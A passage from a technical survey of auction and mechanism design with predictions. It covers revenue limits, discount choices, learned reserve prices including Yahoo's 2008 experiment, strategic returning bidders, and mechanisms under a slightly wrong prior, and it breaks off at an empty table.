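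The share shrinks further as the overestimate grows, because a larger Δ adds payments. The mechanism allows the seller to prevent this by choosing γ after calculating Δ. If γ is Δ/16 and *L* is 2, there are always five payments, and the mechanism keeps at least a fifth of VCG revenue whatever the prediction.

### Two limits on revenue

Randomising can reduce the revenue lost to an overestimate, but it can't recover the revenue lost to an underestimate. Suppose the seller correctly predicts that X is worth at least 7 to bidder 1. A welfare-consistent mechanism must choose the efficient allocation for every type in the predicted set. The proof from the last section then applies to that set, so the seller can't collect more than 6 on average from bidder 1, who would pay up to 10.

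This limit assumes that the predicted set has no gaps. If it has gaps, as when the seller predicts that a bidder is either a specialist or a generalist, the payments that Prasad and colleagues derived can be higher.

The other limit concerns predictions that are usually too high. Suppose a seller predicts that an item is worth at least 100 to a buyer, but her value is actually random. It follows the distribution that Goldberg and colleagues used for unlimited copies, in which the value is at least *x* with probability 1/*x*, except that it never goes above 100. Every price from 1 to 100 then earns exactly 1 on average. Her average value is 1 + ln 100, or about 5.6, so the seller collects at most 18 per cent of it.

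Balcan and colleagues prove a limit on revenue for any number of bidders and outcomes. Let *m* be the smallest value that the prediction allows for a bidder's favourite outcome. If *m* is above 1 and the prediction doesn't depend on the other bids, then for some distributions of types, no welfare-consistent mechanism with VCG-style payments collects more than 1/(1 + ln *m*) of the bidder's average value.

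They conclude that nobody can substantially improve on their mechanism. The limit has the same logarithmic form as their guarantee for overestimates, but it is little help in choosing discounts, because in the example a seller who fully trusts the prediction also reaches it. That seller charges 100, sells 1 per cent of the time and earns 1 on average.

Both limits apply only to sellers who want the efficient allocation whenever the predictions are true. Balcan and colleagues also extend weakest-type payments to auctions that maximise a weighted version of welfare. Such an auction might favour small firms, or leave an item unsold unless someone bids enough for it. Their guarantees carry over, but they then compare revenue with the welfare of the auction's chosen allocation, which may be less than OPT. Researchers do not yet know how close any of these mechanisms comes to the best possible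 combinations of welfare and revenue.

### Choosing the discounts

Balcan and colleagues give no rule for choosing *L* and γ. They suggest learning both values from data, and leave open how a seller with some idea of the likely errors should choose them.

Each bidder's price is her VCG payment plus a surcharge, and she stays if the surcharge is no more than the welfare she actually adds. Bidder 1's VCG payment is zero, so the seller is in effect posting a price to one buyer whose value is 10 and whose predicted value is Δ. Prasad and colleagues studied almost the same problem, with a predicted price for unlimited copies, and found exactly how much consistency a seller must give up for each degree of tolerance. The constraint in their result is that the probabilities of the different prices sum to 1. The mechanism with *L* = 2 and γ = 1 sets a surcharge of zero with probability 1/5, and then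 earns nothing from bidder 1.

Their random discounts can be used directly in the multi-item mechanism. The seller multiplies Δ by a random number *Z* between 0 and 1 and uses the result as the surcharge. Payments still don't depend on the bidder's own bid and never exceed the weakest-type payment, so the mechanism remains truthful and welfare-consistent. The last column of this table uses the rule from the section on unlimited copies, in which *Z* is below *z* with probability *z*⁴.

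| Predicted minimum for X | *L* = 2, γ = 1 | *L* = 1.25, γ = 1 | Surcharge of *Z*Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| 11.1 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| 12 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| 15 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The *Z* rule earns more than the mechanism with *L* = 2 and γ = 1 in each of the first four rows, and by the widest margin when the prediction is exactly right. For predictions between those rows, the order sometimes reverses. At a prediction of 14, for example, the *Z* rule earns about 2.8 and the other mechanism earns 3.25. The *Z* rule has no fixed chance of charging only the VCG payment, so if rivals are strong and VCG revenue is high, a seller should also run plain VCG some fixed fraction of the time.

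*L* controls how far too high a prediction can be before the seller earns only VCG revenue, as the middle column shows. The lowest surcharge above zero is Δ(1 − 1/*L*), so the seller earns more than that revenue only if Δ is at most *L*/(*L* − 1) times the welfare the bidder really adds. That factor is 2 for *L* = 2, 5 for *L* = 1.25 and about 1.05 for *L* = 20. In this example, lowering *L* from 2 to 1.25 barely reduces revenue when the prediction is right and raises it considerably when the prediction is moderately too high.

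Some predictions assign probabilities to several possibilities. A model might give 80 per cent to "X is worth 11 or more to bidder 1" and 20 per cent to "X is worth between 7 and 11". Balcan and colleagues draw one of the two sets according to these probabilities and then proceed as before, which keeps the guarantees on average but can waste information. Suppose the probabilities are right, the bidder is always the weakest type in her set, and the seller adds no discount. Drawing a set at random means charging 10 with probability 0.8 and 6 otherwise. She refuses the price of 10 a fifth of the time, so average revenue is 7.6. Always charging 10 earns 8 on average. Balcan and colleagues ask whether a mechanism could make better use of the whole distribution.

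### Knowing the ratios but not the scale

A seller may know how a buyer's values for different items compare, but not how high they are. An estate agent, for example, may know that a buyer pays by the square metre, so a flat twice as large is worth twice as much to her. This information doesn't help the mechanisms described so far, because it allows values close to zero, so the weakest-type payment is just the VCG payment.

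If the seller also knows that all the values lie between 1 and *H*, it helps to guess the scale of each bidder's values at random. Suppose *H* is 16, and the seller knows that bidder 1 values X and Y equally and that bidder 2 values them in the ratio 5 to 4. For bidder 1, the seller picks 8, 4, 2 or 1 at random, pretends that this is her value for each item, and charges the weakest-type payment for that pretended type. She pays the number picked, which averages 3.75. For bidder 2, the seller picks from the same four numbers and pretends that the result is her value for X. She refuses the 8 and accepts the others, so she pays 1.75 on average. The seller earns 5.50 on average from the two bidders, while VCG earns nothing.

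In general, *k* unknown numbers may determine a bidder's type. The seller then draws a power of two for each number. Balcan and colleagues prove that expected welfare is at least OPT/log₂*H*, and that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{revenue}]\ \ge\ \frac{\mathrm{OPT}}{2k(\log_2 H)^k}.$$

Some combination of powers always gives a pretended type between half the true type and the true type. The seller draws that combination with probability at least 1/(*k*(log₂*H*)*ᵏ*), in which case the bidder pays at least half her value. In the example, the formula gives a guarantee of about 1.9.

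The guarantee falls quickly as *k* grows. If *H* is 1,024, the guarantee is 5 per cent of OPT for one unknown number, 0.25 per cent for two and less than 0.02 per cent for three. The proof also requires each number to affect a separate group of outcomes. This holds for one price per square metre for flats in the north of a city and another for flats in the south, but not for a price per square metre plus a premium for a view, because both numbers affect the same flat. The ratios must also be correct, because the guarantee does not allow for errors in them.

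### Advice about who should win

The seller's information may be about the outcome instead of the buyers' values. Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Vlachos (2024), in *Mechanism design augmented with output advice*, study a seller who receives a recommended allocation and doesn't know how good it is. They point out that records of past auctions sometimes show who won, and perhaps the prices, but not what the losers were willing to pay.

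A recommended allocation helps when there are too many allocations to search. A standard way to stay truthful then is to fix a shorter list before the bidding, choose the best allocation on it and charge VCG-style payments based on that list. Christodoulou and colleagues add the recommended allocation to the list.

If the seller in the two-item example can only consider giving both items to the same bidder, the best welfare is 10 out of a possible 15, because each bidder wants just one item. Advice to give Y to bidder 1 and X to bidder 2 raises welfare to 15. Advice that swaps the two items still raises it to 14. If the advice is terrible, the seller ignores it and welfare stays at 10.

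This means that consistency is 1 and robustness is as high as without the advice. The seller doesn't have to trade one for the other because the seller can tell from the bids how good the recommended allocation is, and comparing it with the others on the list gives nobody a reason to lie. A predicted payment is different because if the seller checked it against a bidder's own bid, the bidder could lower the payment by changing her bid.

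Christodoulou and colleagues judge advice by how good the recommended outcome is under the true types, not by how far the predicted types are from the true ones. In one example, *n* machines must process *n* − 1 jobs, and each machine's processing times are private. A scheduler takes the seller's place and wants all the jobs finished as early as possible. The predicted time is one hour for every job on every machine, except that the last machine is very slightly slower. The last machine is actually very slightly faster than the others. Two earlier mechanisms then give it all the jobs, and the work takes almost *n* − 1 hours instead of one.

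Their own mechanism uses only a recommended assignment. It moves a job to another machine only if that machine is *n*/β times as fast as the recommended one, where β is a setting between 1 and *n*. With ten machines and β = 2, another machine would have to be five times as fast, so every job in the example stays on its recommended machine and the work takes one hour. With these settings, the finishing time is at most three times the shortest possible if the recommendation is the best assignment, and at most 50 times however bad the recommendation is.

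Advice about the allocation does not raise revenue for a seller who requires welfare consistency. Suppose an adviser correctly says that bidder 1 should win Y. The weakest type that fits this advice values both items at zero, because giving her Y is then as good as any other use of it. Welfare with that type is 5, the same as without her, so she pays zero, as in VCG. Balcan and colleagues prove that the same holds for any advice that only narrows down which allocation is efficient. It holds because, for each allocation consistent with the advice, some bidder type values it just enough to tie with the best allocation that leaves her out.

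If the adviser says only that the largest possible welfare is 15, without saying how to reach it, the seller can charge bidder 1 15 − 5 = 10 and bidder 2 15 − 10 = 5, for a total of 15, which is all of OPT. A prediction can also be perfect for welfare but useless for revenue. If the seller predicts that both items are worth 100 to bidder 1, the recommended allocation is right, but bidder 1 faces a payment of 100 and leaves.

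Prasad and colleagues also classify their predicted price for unlimited copies as a kind of output advice, and it does raise revenue, because it gives information about how much buyers will pay.

### Excluding someone outside an auction

The mechanism must be able to exclude a bidder when a wrong prediction sets her price too high. In an auction this is simple, because she receives no items. Balcan and colleagues also consider problems in which a group chooses one outcome for everybody, such as where a homeowners' association should build a swimming pool. To exclude a resident, the association would have to build the pool and keep her out of it.

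If the association can't keep a resident out of the pool, truthfulness fails. Suppose she values a pool near her house at $300 and the mechanism would charge her $250. If she reports honestly, she gains $50. If she reports $200 and the association would still choose the same site, the mechanism waives her payment because the charge exceeds her reported value. If she can still swim, she gains $300. Balcan and colleagues note that such settings may need a specially designed outside option, so that exclusion leaves her exactly as well off as not taking part. They leave the design of that option to each application.

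## Predictions learned from past bids

The mechanisms so far take the prediction as given, but a seller usually builds it from records of earlier sales. The predictor's accuracy limits the revenue it can bring in, and returning buyers can affect that accuracy because their bids become part of the records.

### From a bid predictor to a price

The 2017 paper on reserve prices mentioned in the first section came out of online advertising, where a seller auctions trillions of slightly different ad slots and may never have sold a given kind before. In it, Muñoz Medina and Vassilvitskii (2017), in *Revenue Optimization with Approximate Bid Predictions*, give the seller a model that predicts the bid for a slot from features such as the ad's size and the type of device. Bids lie between 0 and 1. The model's accuracy is η, where η² is the average squared difference between the predicted and the actual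 bid. (In earlier sections η was a ratio, with 1 for a perfect prediction. Here a perfect model has η = 0.)

As with the noisy predictions for a single buyer, posting the predicted bid as the price loses half the sales if the model is equally likely to be slightly too high or slightly too low. The seller can fix this by subtracting η^(2/3) from every prediction, but then loses revenue in three ways. The predictions may be too low on average, which costs at most η, and the discount costs η^(2/3). The reduced price may also still exceed the bid, which happens with probability at most η²/η^(4/3) = η^(2/3), because large errors must be rare if the average squared error is small. The total loss is at most η + 2η^(2/3), or about 0.10 when η = 0.01. The paper gives a looser bound, with √η in place of η in the first term.

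The paper's main algorithm adapts the discount to the data. It sorts past auctions into *k* groups with similar predictions, and in each group it picks the price that would have earned the most on the actual bids. If half the bids in a group were 0.55 and half were 0.65, it charges 0.55, which earns 0.55, because 0.65 would earn only 0.325. Where the model is less accurate, the bids in a group are more spread out and the algorithm usually discounts more. Write *B* for the average bid. The gap between *B* and the average revenue is then at most

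$$(12\,B\,\eta^2)^{1/3}$$

plus terms that vanish as the number of past auctions grows. If *B* is 0.5, a model with η = 0.01 loses at most 0.084, or 17 per cent of the average bid. With η = 0.1 the limit is 0.39, so the seller can count on only 0.11. Making the model ten times as accurate shrinks the limit by a factor of 4.6.

The loss falls this slowly because even a small spread in bids can cause a much larger loss. Suppose the buyer from the last section, whose value is at least *p* with probability 1/*p*, has her value capped at 1.1 instead of 100. Every price from 1 to 1.1 still earns exactly 1, while her average value is 1.095. The seller therefore loses 0.095, more than five times the standard deviation of 0.017. Muñoz Medina and Vassilvitskii prove that the best price loses at most (3*B*σ²)^(1/3) when the standard deviation is σ. That bound is 0.099 here.

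They tested the algorithm on bids from Google's ad exchange, with 100,000 auctions for each of four pairs of publisher and advertiser. On these bids, it earned up to 30 per cent more on average than the best earlier method, and a fixed discount never beat it. On artificial data with very accurate predictions, the fixed discount did better because the bids within each group still varied somewhat. The tests replay old bids, which assumes that advertisers would have bid the same under the new prices.

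### How many past sales a seller needs

*The Sample Complexity of Auctions with Side Information* (Devanur, Huang and Psomas, 2015) studies a seller of a single item who sees one number between 0 and 1 for each bidder, called the bidder's signal. The signal might reflect the bidder's income or how often people click on her ads. The paper assumes that a bidder with a higher signal is at least as likely to accept any given price as a bidder with a lower one.

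The seller has records of past bidders' values and signals, but probably none with exactly the same signal as a new bidder. The seller can instead take the past bidders whose signals are just below the new bidder's and use their values to design Myerson's auction. These values tend to be lower than the new bidder's, so the seller is likely to underestimate. This is safe because, as Devanur and colleagues prove, an auction designed for one set of distributions earns at least as much when the values come from higher distributions.

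For one buyer without signals, a seller who wants all but a fraction ε of the best revenue needs a number of records roughly proportional to 1/ε³. With signals, the number grows at least as fast as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes at least sixteen times as many records instead of about eight. The known method needs even more when a few buyers bring in much of the revenue. If the top 1 per cent of signals account for 10 per cent of revenue, a sample of 1,000 past buyers contains only about ten buyers with those signals.

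Muñoz Medina and Vassilvitskii object that a single number cannot adequately describe an ad slot and that nobody can verify the assumption about higher signals. Their bound needs neither a single-number description nor that assumption, but it compares revenue with the average bid and guarantees almost nothing when the model is poor.

### An artificial competitor for each bidder

For auctions of several items, Balcan, Prasad and Sandholm (2025), in *Increasing Revenue in Efficient Combinatorial Auctions by Learning to Generate Artificial Competition*, start from weakest-type VCG, which no efficient auction can beat if bidders must never lose money. They replace the weakest type with a stronger one, an artificial competitor $c_i$, which the seller chooses for bidder *i* using past data and the other bids of the day:

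$$p_i=w(c_i,\theta_{-i})-\sum_{j\ne i}\theta_j[\alpha^*].$$

Like the weakest type, the competitor only sets the price. The seller chooses the competitor without using bidder *i*'s own bid that day, so honest bidding remains optimal in that auction. If the competitor would add more to welfare than the bidder does, the price exceeds her value by $w(c_i,\theta_{-i})-w(\theta)$, the same quantity as the error in the last section.

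Such a bidder always left there, but here she may accept a slightly higher price. In the paper's example, a television company that bid $10 million for broadcasting rights pays another $10,000 to avoid losing them. Balcan and colleagues therefore relax individual rationality. An auction is (π, κ)-individually rational if it overcharges a bidder with probability at most 1 − π and never by more than κ. Krishna and Perry's weaker rule, that a bidder must not lose on average, requires her to know how her rivals' values are distributed and doesn't limit how much she can lose in a single auction.

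The television company does not fit the model well, since the model defines a bidder's value as the most she would pay. If the company agrees to pay $10,010,000, either the rights were worth more to it than its bid or it is knowingly taking a loss to close the deal. Balcan and colleagues call their model of bidders stylised and ask for a better one.

### The best competitor when the seller knows the odds

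Suppose bidders always accept an overcharge of up to κ, and the seller knows the distribution of types. Fix the rivals' bids. Let $w_{\min}$ be welfare with the bidder's weakest possible type, and let $W_\pi$ be the level of welfare that her type reaches with probability π. The best competitor is one that produces a welfare of

$$\min\{\,w_{\min}+\kappa,\ W_\pi\,\}.$$

A stronger competitor would either overcharge the weakest type by more than κ or overcharge bidders too often. By revenue equivalence, the competitor is the only part of the payment a seller can change while keeping the auction efficient and truthful, so this auction earns the most. The set of possible types must be convex, as for weakest-type VCG.

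With a single item, suppose the bidder's value is uniform between 7 and 12 and the highest rival bid is 3. Weakest-type VCG charges 7. If π is 95 per cent and κ is 0.5, the seller charges 7.25 and overcharges her 5 per cent of the time. If κ is 0.1 instead, the seller charges 7.10. The gain over weakest-type VCG cannot exceed κ per bidder, so in the television example, knowing the full distribution adds at most $10,000 in revenue on a $10 million sale.

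A seller may know only quantiles, such as a set of types that contains the bidder's true type 95 per cent of the time, another that contains it 90 per cent of the time, and so on. The caps must then hold for every distribution that fits these sets. The seller replaces $W_\pi$ with the weakest type in the 95 per cent set and keeps the cap of κ. The resulting auction is again the best efficient one, provided the sets change continuously and their weakest type gets stronger as they shrink. In the worst distribution, every bidder is the weakest type of some set.

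If bidders won't pay more than their value for what they receive, a seller who wants more revenue must sometimes give up the efficient allocation. Balcan and colleagues don't expect a simple formula for that case, since it would also solve the open problem of finding the revenue-optimal auction for several items.

### A rule that overcharges half the time

The paper uses a small example to compare its caps with Krishna and Perry's auction. Two bidders compete for items A and B, and each can use only one. Each bidder's values for A and B add up to 1, and her value for A is uniform between 0 and 1, independently of her rival's. The efficient allocation gives A to whoever values it more. If bidder 1 values A at *a* and bidder 2 values it at *x*, welfare under that allocation is 1 + |*a* − *x*|.

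Before seeing any bids, Krishna and Perry's seller picks as bidder 1's weakest type the one that minimises the average of this welfare over *x*. That type is *a* = ½, a bidder who values both items at ½. If bidder 2 values A at 1 and B at 0, bidder 2 wins A and bidder 1 wins B. If bidder 1 were the weakest type, welfare would be 1 + ½. Bidder 1 pays that amount minus bidder 2's value, 1½ − 1 = ½, for B. Her value for B is uniform between 0 and 1, so half the time she pays more than it is worth to her.

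A seller who caps the frequency at 1 − π waits for bidder 2's bid and then uses a competitor who values A at π and B at 1 − π. Bidder 1 pays 1 − π for B, and her value is below that with probability exactly 1 − π. (The paper prints the competitor's two values the other way round, which would overcharge her with probability π.)

The table gives averages over all types of both bidders. These averages leave out κ and are calculated as if the bidders accept every overcharge. On average, a bidder values her item at 0.667.

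| Auction | Average payment per bidder | How often a bidder is overcharged | Largest overcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.083 | never | 0 |
| Weakest-type VCG | 0.333 | never | 0 |
| Competitor, 1 per cent cap | 0.338 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Competitor, 10 per cent cap | 0.386 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Krishna and Perry | 0.583 | 37.5% | 0.50 |

Krishna and Perry's high revenue comes from bidders who often lose money and sometimes lose a lot. If losses are capped at a level bidders would probably tolerate, most of the gain over weakest-type VCG disappears.

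The paper defines the frequency cap as an average over all bids, but its auction applies the cap separately to each list of rivals' bids. In the example, Krishna and Perry's auction meets an average cap of 37.5 per cent and collects 0.583 per bidder, compared with 0.556 for the competitor auction. The competitor auction is optimal if the cap must hold whatever the rivals bid.

### Learning the competitor from records

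A seller rarely knows the distribution but may have past bids. Balcan and colleagues assume that each bidder's type is independent of the others' and comes from the same distribution every time. In the version for bidders who refuse all overcharges, the seller does the following for each bidder.

1. Combine each of her past bids with the rivals' bids from today, and find the largest welfare for each combination.
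2. Treat each past bid in turn as the competitor. Count how many of her past bids it would have overcharged, and calculate what the rest would have paid on average.
3. Discard competitors that would have overcharged too many, and use the one with the highest average payment.

An overcharged bidder's items go unsold, as in the last section. If bidders accept overcharges of up to κ, the seller picks the strongest competitor that meets both caps.

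In the two-item example with X and Y, suppose we have ten past bids from bidder 1. The table shows the welfare that each bid produces with two different rivals.

| Past bid for X and Y | Rival bids 5 for X, 4 for Y | Rival bids 9 for X, 1 for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 11 | 12 |
| 6 and 7 | 12 | 16 |
| 9 and 5 | 13 | 14 |
| 4 and 8 | 13 | 17 |
| 8 and 9 | 14 | 18 |
| 10 and 10 | 15 | 19 |
| 12 and 6 | 16 | 15 |
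| 5 and 11 | 16 | 20 |
| 11 and 12 | 17 | 21 |
| 13 and 9 | 17 | 18 |

If the seller is willing to lose one sale in ten and the rival bids 5 and 4, the best competitor is the past bid of 6 and 7. It would have set too high a price for only the first bid in the table and earned 6.6 on average, against 6.4 for the weakest past bid. Bidder 1, who values each item at 10 today, wins Y and pays 12 − 5 = 7. Without the limit on lost sales, the seller would use a competitor with a welfare of 13, lose two sales in ten and earn 6.7 on average. If the rival bids 9 and 1 instead, the best competitor within the limit is the past bid of 9 and 5, and the price of Y is 14 − 9 = 5. Most earlier methods can't adjust to the rival's bids because they fix the auction's settings before anyone bids.

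Ten records are far too few for a guarantee. Let *H* be the highest possible bid, *b* the number of packages each bidder may bid on and *n* the number of bidders. To come within 2ε of the best average payment from each bidder, with probability 1 − δ, the seller needs a number of past auctions proportional to

$$\frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(b\log b+\log\frac n\delta\right).$$

The frequency cap can also be exceeded by up to 2ε. With bids between 0 and 1, ten bidders bidding on ten packages each, δ of 5 per cent and ε of 0.005, the expression is about a million, but the exact requirement depends on a constant that the paper doesn't give. Spectrum regulators hold an auction every few years and have let each bidder bid on up to 500 packages in Canada and 4,000 in the United Kingdom. The bound may be higher than necessary, because once the rivals' bids are known, a competitor affects the price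 only through one number, the welfare it produces. The number of packages may therefore matter much less than it does in the formula.

The computation is manageable because it calls the routine that finds the efficient allocation once for each past bid, and the seller can handle each bidder separately. For some other families of auctions, finding the best settings from data takes exponentially many records.

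### Why related values break the method

The algorithm pairs bidder 1's old bids with today's rival bids as if they could have occurred together. This is valid only if her values don't depend on what the rivals bid.

Suppose a gallery sells paintings that may be forgeries, and every collector bids around 100 for a genuine one and around 10 for a fake. The collectors can tell which is which, but the gallery can't. If the first collector's records all come from genuine paintings and today's is a fake, she values it at 10 and her rivals bid 9. Her records suggest a competitor at about 95, so she refuses to buy and the painting goes unsold. If her records all come from fakes and today's painting is genuine, the competitor is too weak to raise the price above her rivals' bids.

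In the extreme case, none of her past types is possible given what the rivals bid today, so the records contain no information about her. The formula for a known distribution allows related values, and the rivals' bids reveal the most about a bidder when values are related. The learning guarantee therefore fails where the rivals' bids would be most useful. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that values are related in most real markets and suggest using methods for learning from data that differ from the case at hand.

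### Reserve prices at Yahoo

The best-known field test of prices learned from bids took place at Yahoo in 2008. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2009) describes how the company changed the reserve prices for ads next to its search results. Advertisers bid per click on a keyword. The highest bidder gets the top position, the next gets the one below, and each pays the next highest bid. Before the change, the reserve was 10 cents a click on every keyword.

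Reserves raise revenue by a larger percentage in these auctions than in the sale of one item. Suppose two advertisers have values that are uniform between 0 and 1, and the lower position gets 70 per cent as many clicks as the top one. Without a reserve, the two compete only for the extra 30 per cent of clicks, and the search engine earns 0.1 on average. A reserve of ½ raises this by 375 per cent, to 0.475. For a single item, the same reserve raises average revenue by 25 per cent.

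Yahoo estimated the distribution of advertisers' values for 461,648 keywords. It assumed a lognormal distribution and chose the one that best reproduced the number of bidders, the average bid and the spread of bids in several weeks of data. It then calculated the best reserve price for each keyword. The median reserve was 20 cents, and a tenth of the keywords had a reserve of at least 72 cents.

Yahoo set most reserves about halfway between 10 cents and the calculated price. In a simulation of a typical keyword with six bidders, a reserve of 10 cents earned 86 per cent of the best revenue and the halfway price earned 96 per cent, while overshooting by the same amount could lose considerably more revenue. Yahoo's discount protected against overestimates, as the discounts in the theoretical results do.

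The company picked 95 per cent of the keywords at random for the new reserves and left the rest at 10 cents. Ostrovsky and Schwarz compared 30 days before the change with 30 days in August 2008. Revenue per keyword rose by 13 per cent more in the treated group. That figure depended heavily on a few keywords whose search traffic had changed, and leaving out a single untreated keyword cut it to about 8 per cent. When they held the number of searches fixed, the gain was 2.7 per cent and clearly distinguishable from chance. The effect varied widely between kinds of keyword.

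| Keywords | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|
| All | +2.7% |
| At least 10 searches a day | +3.3% |
| Fewer than 10 searches a day | −2.2% |
| Calculated reserve of 20 cents or more | +3.8% |
| Calculated reserve below 20 cents | −9.2% |
| Fewer than 5.5 advertisers on average | about +10% |
| At least 5.5 advertisers on average | about +2.5% |

Revenue on rarely searched keywords may have fallen because limited data made the estimates less accurate, or because advertisers pay little attention to their bids there. On keywords with low calculated reserves, the company's discounts for popular ads may have lowered some advertisers' reserves below the old 10 cents. The published article, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2023), also reports a substantial increase in revenue.

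*Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports a much larger gain, 35 per cent, from an experiment at a major publisher. That gain is measured against having no reserve, whereas Yahoo already had one, which it had raised in steps from 1 cent in 1998 to 10 cents in 2003. The study also found that advertisers need a minimum number of views for a campaign, and that a pricing model that accounts for this raises revenue by another nine percentage points. The bids a seller has recorded therefore depend partly on the old reserve, as well as on the advertisers.

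### Bidders who come back

Yahoo's estimates treated each auction as separate. Ostrovsky and Schwarz point out that advertisers will change their bids if they know those bids will determine future reserve prices. Yahoo ignored this, partly because one advertiser among many has little influence on the estimate. The experiment measured only one month after the change, so it provides little evidence of how advertisers would respond once they had worked out the rule.

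Suppose one regular buyer values each item at an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and has no rivals, and the seller sets the price that would earn the most given her past bids. If she bids honestly, the price is ½. She gains ⅛ per item on average, and the seller earns ¼. If she always bids half her value, her bids are uniform between 0 and ½, and the seller lowers the price to ¼. She now gains ¼ per item, and the seller earns ⅛. In any one auction she would do better to bid honestly, since at a price of ¼ her low bids lose her the items she values between ¼ and ½. She gives up those small gains to keep the price low.

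A bidder with rivals loses auctions by bidding low, but she can manipulate the price more subtly. *Learning to bid in revenue-maximizing auctions* (Nedelec, El Karoui and Perchet, 2019) studies a second-price auction in which the seller sets each bidder's reserve price to maximize revenue given her distribution of bids. Suppose the bidder has one honest rival, and both have values uniform between 0 and 1. If she is honest, her reserve is ½. Instead, she can bid honestly when her value *x* is above ½ and bid 1/(4(1 − *x*)), which is more than her value, when it is below. For example, she bids 0.3125 when her value is 0.2.

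The seller now sees bids for which every reserve between ¼ and ½ looks equally good. If the seller picks the lowest, the bidder wins many auctions she would have lost under the old reserve. Her average gain rises by 58 per cent, from 0.083 to 0.132, while her average payment to the seller stays at 0.208. She sometimes pays more than an item is worth to her, which Nedelec and colleagues sum up as "Lose small to win big." However, a tiny change in her bids can make the seller return to the high reserve. In one of their simulations, the reserve jumped in this way from 0.18 to 0.58, and the bidder's gain fell from 0.14 to 0.09.

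A bidder can also manipulate the learned competitor easily. If the seller accepts losing one sale in a hundred, the competitor can't be much stronger than the weakest 1 per cent of her past bids, so she needs to distort only slightly more than 1 per cent of the records. If she had bid nothing in the first two auctions in the table of ten past bids, any competitor stronger than zero would charge more than she bid in at least two of the ten auctions, and the price of Y would fall from 7 to 0.

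Consistency and robustness don't solve this problem, because both compare revenue with buyers' true values and assume that buyers report them, which returning buyers may not do. The shared price from past markets, described in the section on unlimited copies, has the same weakness if the same buyers appear in successive markets.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is for the seller to set each bidder's price using only the other bidders' past bids, which extends the argument about bid-independent prices over time. Ostrovsky and Schwarz note that this would have solved Yahoo's problem, but the company wanted all advertisers on a keyword to face the same reserve, adjusted only for ad quality.

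The remedy also loses revenue when bidders differ. Suppose a seller has a copy for each of two buyers, one with values uniform between 0 and 1 and the other with values uniform between 0 and 2. The best prices are ½ and 1, which earn 0.75 in total. If the seller learns each price from the other buyer, the first faces a price of 1 and never buys, the second faces ½, and revenue falls to 0.375. A competitor learned from the bidder's own records avoids this mistake, but she can spoil those records. *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, 2020) studies the problem for identical items and forward-looking buyers. The survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) describes that setting as one with almost identical bidders.

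Another approach is to set one price for a very large number of bidders, so that none of them can move it enough to make lying worthwhile. But at Yahoo, reserves raised revenue by about 10 per cent on keywords with few advertisers and 2.5 per cent on the others, so this protection is weakest where reserves earn the most. Nedelec and colleagues mention a mechanism by Ashlagi and co-authors that keeps honesty optimal even though the seller learns from the same bidders' earlier bids, but they describe it as complicated.

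Other results require buyers to care less about the future than the seller does, which means they give up less today to lower tomorrow's price. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh recount earlier research on shops that adjust prices to customers' past purchases, which found that this can reduce the seller's revenue when customers anticipate it and raise it when enough of them don't.

Whether buyers look ahead depends on the market. Most people on eBay bid in only a few auctions, so they have almost nothing to gain from distorting the records. On advertising exchanges, a few intermediaries bid for many companies, billions of times a day. These exchanges give a seller the most data to learn from, but their bidders also have the strongest reasons to distort it.

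## Several items and a slightly wrong distribution of types

A seller with good records can estimate the distribution of buyers' types and design the best mechanism for it. The prediction is then a prior, and any estimated prior is slightly wrong. With several items for sale, a mechanism designed for a slightly wrong prior can lose a disproportionately large amount of revenue.

### What a correct prior allows

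VCG and weakest-type VCG are both Groves mechanisms, the truthful mechanisms from the first section that differ only in their choice of $h_i$. Balcan and colleagues show how a seller with a correct prior can choose the best $h_i$ for each bidder separately:

$$h_i=\arg\max_{h}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h-\sum_{j\ne i}\theta_j[\alpha^*]\Big)\,\mathbf 1\big\{h\le w(\hat\theta_i,\theta_{-i})\big\}\Big].$$

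Here $\hat\theta_i$ is a type drawn from the prior conditional on the other bidders' reports, and $\alpha^*$ is the efficient allocation for that type. A bidder who adds too little welfare to cover $h$ gets nothing, so raising $h$ works like raising a posted price. For each possible type, the seller needs only the bidder's value for the efficient allocation and the total welfare. If the ten past bids in the last section were the exact prior, the best $h$ against the rival who bids 5 and 4 would be 13, the same as the seller's choice there without a limit on lost sales.

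With one item and independent values from the same regular prior, this mechanism is Myerson's auction. Only the highest bidder can win, and the best $h$ is the monopoly price or the second-highest bid, whichever is larger. When the bidders' priors differ, the two mechanisms are different, because Myerson's auction sometimes sells to a lower bidder, which a Groves mechanism never does. For the two bidders in the first section, with values uniform on 0 to 1 and on 0 to 2, Myerson's auction earns 0.646 on average and the best Groves mechanism earns 0.604.

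With several items the gap can be much wider. Suppose a seller has plenty of A and B, which cost nothing to supply, and each buyer wants only one item. Half the buyers value A at 4 and B at 0. The other half value A at 4 and B at 9. Since buyers don't compete, a Groves mechanism charges the same price for either item, so it earns at most 4.5 per buyer, by charging 9. A menu with A at 4 and B at 9 earns 6.5 per buyer, which is the most the buyers would pay.

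### A buyer who switches to the cheaper item

A buyer who values A at exactly 4 and B at exactly 9 gains nothing from buying either at those prices, and the seller relies on her to break the tie by choosing B. If B is really worth 8.9 to her, buying it would leave her 0.1 worse off, so she takes A instead, and revenue from her falls from 9 to 4.

For a single item, *Randomly Wrong Signals* guards against such errors by subtracting a fixed buffer from the price, which works because the buyer's only alternative is to buy nothing. Here, taking 0.5 off both prices gives her a gain of 0.5 from A and 0.4 from B, so she still chooses A and the seller earns 3.5.

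A percentage discount does work, because it takes more off the more expensive item. With 5 per cent off both prices, A costs 3.8 and leaves her 0.2, while B costs 8.55 and leaves her 0.35, so she buys B. In general, a discount of τ improves B relative to A by 9τ − 4τ = 5τ, so she stays with B as long as the seller has overestimated its value by at most 5τ. The table shows the revenue from this buyer, with ties going to the seller.

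| True value of B | No discount | 0.5 off each price | 5 per cent off | 10 per cent off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
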